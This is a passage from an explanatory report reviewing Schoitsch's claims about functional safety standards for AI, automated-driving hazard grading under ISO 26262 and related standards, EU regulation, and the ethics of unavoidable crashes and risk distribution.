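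This seems to support the view that existing system-level standards already cover much of the problem, but Nolte and colleagues claim only that traditional engineering rigour is necessary for safe AI. Developers still have to show that the data are adequate and that small changes in the input don't upset the output. They also need to connect a model's accuracy score to the risk of the whole vehicle, and Nolte and colleagues found no specific method for this even in ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's recent document on AI. Their position paper uses a hypothetical case and does not measure how much risk comes from each source. The balance probably differs in a factory, where engineers control the lighting, the layout and who may enter, so weaknesses in the network itself would account for a larger share of the risk.

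Schoitsch's claim therefore holds best for level A1, where a complex network makes the safety decision. It is too broad because existing standards handle hazard analysis, the conventional software around the network, and designs with an independent guard reasonably well.

### What an assessor can certify against

Some engineers doubt that the new documents help much with the A1 case. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*, by Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025), is a study of TR 5469. The table above gives good grounds for the title's verdict. For Class II, the result at every level from A1 to C is an "appropriate set of requirements" that the developer has to work out. The classification sets no maximum miss rate or minimum test size, so two competent assessors could examine the same detector and reach opposite conclusions without either contradicting TR 5469.

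Michael Kindermann, who worked on TR 5469 and is head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, has answered that the report was never meant to standardise AI. Kindermann (2023) wrote in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* that the AI and safety specialists first needed a common language, since even "risk" meant different things to them. The published report defines risk both as the combination of the probability and severity of harm and as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. His defence is fair, but assessors still have nothing firmer to apply.

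The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a Technical Specification, so it can contain requirements. The German standards institute DIN states in *Artificial intelligence* that the second part gives guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool, for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. When the ISO/IEC group met in Sydney in October 2025, it was concentrating on managing requirements and software versions and on solid proof that a safety concept works. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, described this as explaining functional safety management to AI developers, some of whom "put some data into a system and cheer" if it behaves nicely. He added that engineers who use AI for safety today may have to justify the decision after an accident, but that they may one day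 have to justify not using it.

TS 22440 was still a draft in June 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications. The presentation highlights an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which concerns levels B1 and B2. Aviation committees published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021 and planned to publish their own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 was unfinished at the time of Schoitsch's 2022 report, but TR 5469 has an annex on how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

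The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of "high-risk" AI, which can include AI that serves as a safety component of a product. A provider can show compliance most easily by following a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, because authorities then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IEC 61508 did not have this status under any EU product directive when *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) appeared, although manufacturers could use it as supporting evidence. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act.

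Under the Act as adopted in 2024, duties were to start in August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until standards were available, but no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on which systems count as high-risk, through its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

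The JTC 21 standards will not supply the missing numbers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that a general AI standard can require risk management, documentation and families of tests, but cannot set one error limit for every industry. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis. The paper proposes that each sector add its own limits and operating conditions to the common methods. The machine safety committees would have to decide how many people the robot's person detector may miss, and in what kind of test.

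## Automated driving and the ethics of machine decisions

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives car makers a common method for deciding how strict a safety requirement must be, but the method relies partly on the driver. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that engineers give a malfunction in a particular driving situation three scores. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often vehicles are in that situation. *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well an average driver could still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning that avoiding it is difficult or impossible.

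If none of the scores is zero, the engineers add them to get an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), the car industry's counterpart to the SIL. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, and 10 means ASIL D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a steering assistant can suddenly pull a car towards oncoming traffic. People could die (S3), and cars often meet oncoming traffic (E4). The grade then depends on what the driver can do to prevent a crash.

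| Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| C1: drivers can easily hold the wheel against the pull | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2: drivers can usually correct it in time | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3: drivers can hardly correct it, or nobody is driving | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

For ASIL D, the target for dangerous hardware failures is ten in a billion hours, a tenth of the figure for ASIL B.

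Schoitsch wrote in 2018 that controllability was "no longer meaningful for automated vehicles". How far this applies to a vehicle depends on how much of the driving it does itself. The engineering society SAE sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver as long as it stays within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would need none anywhere.

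In *Beyond Smart Systems* (2019), Schoitsch wrote that the best vehicles in practice had reached Levels 2 to 3, and that test vehicles claiming more had to carry a trained driver. This was too broad even then, because California had given Waymo a permit for driverless testing in October 2018, and it is now well out of date. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. These are Level 4 services, since each runs only where its operator has prepared it to run.

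### Control without a driver

Engineers can keep using the ISO 26262 method if they assume the worst. Schildbach expected controllability to rise to C3 for most hazards from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to drive at all. The score then no longer separates one hazard from another, but severity and exposure still do. This assumption raises grades throughout the vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that brakes and steering designed for a human driver must also meet the stricter requirements, so engineers have to analyse them again.

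To assume C3 is also to ignore everyone outside the car. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving* describes controllability as the ability of "the driver or others at risk" to act, while some accounts mention only the driver. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 refers to "the persons involved", which supports the wider reading.

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) examines an unmanned vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. It follows a work vehicle at no more than 12 km/h, so only the surrounding traffic can avoid a collision. The team first assigned ASIL D, the strictest grade, to the goal of keeping the vehicle from crossing the hard shoulder's marking, which meant that the sensors, control logic and steering all had to meet that grade.

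The engineers then added a separate safety goal that limits the steering angle, so that a faulty vehicle would drift into the next lane more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. The engineers lowered the grade for crossing the marking to ASIL B and moved ASIL D to the steering limit. Putting a simple laser scanner behind a neural network similarly moves the strictest requirement to the part that is easiest to check.

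The vehicle is a clear but narrow counterexample to Schoitsch's claim. The controllability scores were expert judgements, and Stolte and colleagues expected controllability to be very low for Level 4 and 5 vehicles with passengers.

A recent proposal would give controllability a new meaning for such vehicles. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, split it into two properties. *Transferability* (T0 to T3) is how reliably a vehicle can switch to a backup and reach a safe state in time. *Predictability* (P0 to P3) is how well people nearby can tell what the vehicle will do before they have to react. Zero is the best class for both, and they combine as follows:

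*C = min(3, T + penalty)*

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A driverless taxi that can usually reach the hard shoulder after a fault (T1) and is easy for others to read (P1) gets C1. On a road without a shoulder, it may only be able to stop in its lane (T2). If cyclists there also often misread it (P2), it gets C3. In the steering example, C1 gives ASIL B and C3 gives ASIL D.

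Shinde and colleagues offer the result as supporting evidence and do not want manufacturers to use it to relax a grade. They call their formula illustrative because nobody has yet calibrated it against real hazardous events. Schoitsch was right that the driver's contribution disappears, but other people can still avoid some of the harm, and a good backup can do some of what the driver did.

### Hazards with nothing broken

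A bigger gap is that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A human driver can handle many situations that a car's designers did not foresee. Without a driver, a car can kill someone even when every part works as designed, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from its camera. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

Engineers applying SOTIF sort driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). Once engineers know about a hazard such as low sun, they can add a radar or keep the car off certain roads at certain hours. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder to address. Testing finds some of them, and ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, according to *Towards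 more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

Three newer documents build on this work. The table shows where each could apply to a driverless taxi.

| Document | Main subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Malfunctions | A brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that works as designed | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
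| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI components | The training pictures included too few wheelchair users |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | The whole automated driving system, at Levels 3 and 4 | The operator has to learn from a near miss |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU | The manufacturer has to report a crash |

ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with machine learning. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Like TR 5469, it states what developers must achieve but not how to verify it, a weakness noted in *A Local Agentic AI Framework*.

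ISO/TS 5083 contributes most on what happens after a vehicle goes on sale. In his 2022 report for AI4CSM, Schoitsch considered this the essential difference from the standards for conventional cars, because manufacturers have to learn from incidents of all kinds. The contents list in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) has a full clause on operation, covering field monitoring, changes to vehicles in use, repairs and the handling of crashes. However, ISO exempts any system that was in operation or under development before publication, including the driverless taxis already on the road at that time.

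Schoitsch expected in December 2022 that TS 5083 could appear in 2024. ISO published it on 29 April 2025, more than four years after work began, although he had given three years as typical. PAS 8800 took almost exactly three years, from the experts' first meeting on 7 December 2021 to publication on 13 December 2024. ISO has since marked both documents for revision, TS 5083 only seven months after publication, so the guidance manufacturers now have is still provisional.

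### Reporting what goes wrong

According to Schoitsch's summary, EU Regulation 2022/1426 of August 2022 covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated parking. Manufacturers must notify the authorities and the European Commission of any safety-critical occurrence "without delay". They must also send a yearly report to the authority that approved the vehicle, and must report some occurrences within one month. Reportable events include new safety-relevant scenarios as well as crashes.

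Schoitsch called this reporting "very important", and it is the strongest part of his case on automated driving. Field data are the only way to discover some scenarios that SOTIF engineers have missed. But the manufacturer files the reports, so an authority needs access to the vehicle's own records to check them. The regulation helps by requiring an event data recorder.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training of a model makes earlier proofs of its safety obsolete. A manufacturer that retrains its pedestrian detector to correct a fault after an accident therefore needs new evidence that the whole detector is safe.

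### Decisions in a no-win situation

Even a well-monitored vehicle may face a crash it cannot avoid. Schoitsch discussed such cases in papers for the IDIMT conference on information management from 2018 to 2021, and in an article in the research magazine ERCIM News in 2020. In the article, Schoitsch grouped risky autonomous systems into three kinds:

- technical systems that make decisions in no-win situations, such as cars in traffic and robots working beside people
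- systems that support decisions in government, courts or recruitment and may treat people unfairly
- systems open to deliberate misuse, because they spread information that nobody can prove true or false

The grouping is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. Better braking makes traffic safer, for example, but doesn't help a job applicant who is treated unfairly. One of his examples, taken from newsletters, is a public employment service whose algorithm passed over older women without checking their individual qualifications. The system posed no physical danger, so a functional safety assessment would not have caught the problem.

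In 2018, Schoitsch listed three ideas for dealing with unavoidable crashes: copying average human behaviour, setting priorities for whom to protect, and making the designer of the rules liable. He wrote that each had drawbacks but did not explain them.

Copying human drivers would also copy their mistakes. Shinde and colleagues warn that data from human drivers "may encode unsafe habits", and a driver with half a second left usually reacts without making any choice worth copying. Setting priorities means deciding in advance who matters more. Always protecting passengers puts the risk on pedestrians who gain nothing from the ride, while always yielding to pedestrians invites abuse. Schoitsch cited a British warning that robbers could stop such a car just by stepping in front of it. Making the designer liable determines who pays afterwards, but not what the car should do. It also fits machine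 learning badly, since no programmer wrote the rule that a network follows.

### Why robot laws fall short

Schoitsch doubted that any set of laws for robots could guarantee peaceful coexistence with people in every foreseeable situation. He started from the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other two. Asimov later put a law protecting humanity as a whole above these three.

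The laws conflict in realistic cases. A robot surgeon has to cut a patient to heal him, so it must decide which risk of harm is acceptable. An army robot may be built to injure people. Schoitsch also asked who counts as human, since those who commit genocide have denied that their victims are human. He concluded that "we have to look at the humans behind the AI and robots".

His conclusion is sound, but Asimov's laws are easy to criticise. Asimov wrote them for stories that depend on their failing, and their failure doesn't show that longer and more careful rules would fail too. No safety standard works in every foreseeable situation either. ISO 26262 requires only the absence of unreasonable risk, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers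 therefore make a moral judgement whenever they call a car safe, usually without discussing it.

According to Schoitsch, experts in the ISO/IEC groups on the Internet of Things and AI found that even the definition of individual human rights varied between cultures and legal systems. He suggested concentrating on easier issues within one's own cultural environment. This approach is realistic for a committee that needs broad agreement, but it leaves the hardest questions to national governments and the EU.

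### The German rules

In 2017, a German government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Schoitsch reproduced them in shortened form in his 2019 paper and returned to them in later ones. The commission put human life above animals and property, so a car must accept harm to animals or damage to property if this prevents injury to a person. It prohibited any distinction between victims by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also held that designers cannot standardise decisions in true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

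The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These statements seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to consider when the decision is made. Programming all cars to brake early lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who might be hurt, whereas swerving into one pedestrian to spare two others sacrifices an identifiable person.

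The commission also made licensing conditional on a "positive balance of risks", that is, automated systems must be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If they meet this condition, the remaining unavoidable risks don't rule them out.

Showing such a balance takes a great deal of driving. German roads see roughly four deaths per billion kilometres. By the calculation used earlier for SIL 3, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (4 × 10⁻⁹) = 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower death rate. A thousand taxis each driving 100,000 kilometres a year would need seven and a half years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them can be gathered sooner. But authorities have to license the first vehicles based on a prediction, which makes the reporting duties more important.

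### Distributing risk instead of choosing victims

A positive balance can also hide who bears the remaining risk. If automated cars halved all road deaths but killed more cyclists, the balance would still be positive. Some researchers therefore argue that vehicles should distribute risk fairly in everyday driving, and that ethical analysis should start there rather than with the rare choice between victims. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues made this case in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). One of them, Christoph Lütge, had served on the German commission.

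In their approach, the risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The vehicle compares possible paths by total risk, how equally they spread it, and the worst harm anyone could suffer. The invented figures below show how these criteria can favour different paths when a car comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane.

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total |
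|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pass close to the lorry | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the car has to pass, the option with the lowest total risk puts all of it on the cyclist, while a more equal split raises the total slightly. Waiting has by far the lowest total risk, though it delays the car and leaves the passenger with slightly more risk than passing close to the cyclist would. Waiting is also consistent with the commission's rule that cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

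The approach is more practical than choosing victims, since a car makes thousands of such small decisions for every serious crash. Somebody still has to make the moral choice of how much extra total risk to accept for a fairer split, which is Schoitsch's problem of priorities in smaller decisions. The commission gives some guidance by holding that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The estimates are also a weak point, because they depend on predictions, often from trained models, of what the cyclist and the lorry will do.

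### Surveillance, misuse and Society 5.0

Schoitsch warned that people in Western democracies often don't realise how closely they are watched and controlled, and that politicians tend to use security threats to justify more surveillance. The German commission saw a similar danger in connected driving, and called central control of all vehicles ethically questionable if total surveillance of road users cannot be safely ruled out.

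He also pointed out that research for peaceful purposes can be put to other uses. Drones inspect buildings and help farmers, but armies use them as weapons. Synthetic speech can help people who cannot speak, but he expected this benefit to be marginal compared with the damage from faked recordings. He believed social media had already influenced elections and referendums "in a manner never foreseen before".

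His evidence for these warnings is weaker than for his engineering claims. He relied largely on news reports and comparisons with George Orwell's *1984*. One study he cited found that young adults who use social media heavily feel more isolated, but this doesn't show that social media isolates them, since lonely people may spend more time online. The dangers are real, but his papers offer little basis for judging how large they are.

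Schoitsch discussed a more hopeful model in Society 5.0, a Japanese government strategy from 2016 for a "super-smart society" in which AI, robots and connected devices support an ageing population with a shrinking workforce. He thought its goals sounded very good morally but asked whether they would suit regions with other cultures and economies. In *Towards a Resilient Society* (2020), he added that privacy and human independence were less of a key issue in Japan than in Europe. By 2021, he was suggesting a version of Society 5.0 as a possible goal, provided it took account of the risks and respected regional habits.

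His contrast with Europe needs qualifying, because he offered no evidence for it and the European Commission had formally recognised Japan's protection of personal data as equivalent to the EU's in January 2019. His more general point, that criminals or governments can turn the same connected systems against citizens, applies to Europe as much as to Japan.

His answer was "careful European and international legislation and control", together with high public awareness. He rarely specified what the laws should contain. The incident reporting he praised in Regulation 2022/1426 is a good model because it specifies who must report, to whom and by when. It could also raise public awareness if authorities published what they learn. The German commission had proposed something similar in 2017, an independent public agency that would systematically draw lessons from accidents with automated vehicles.
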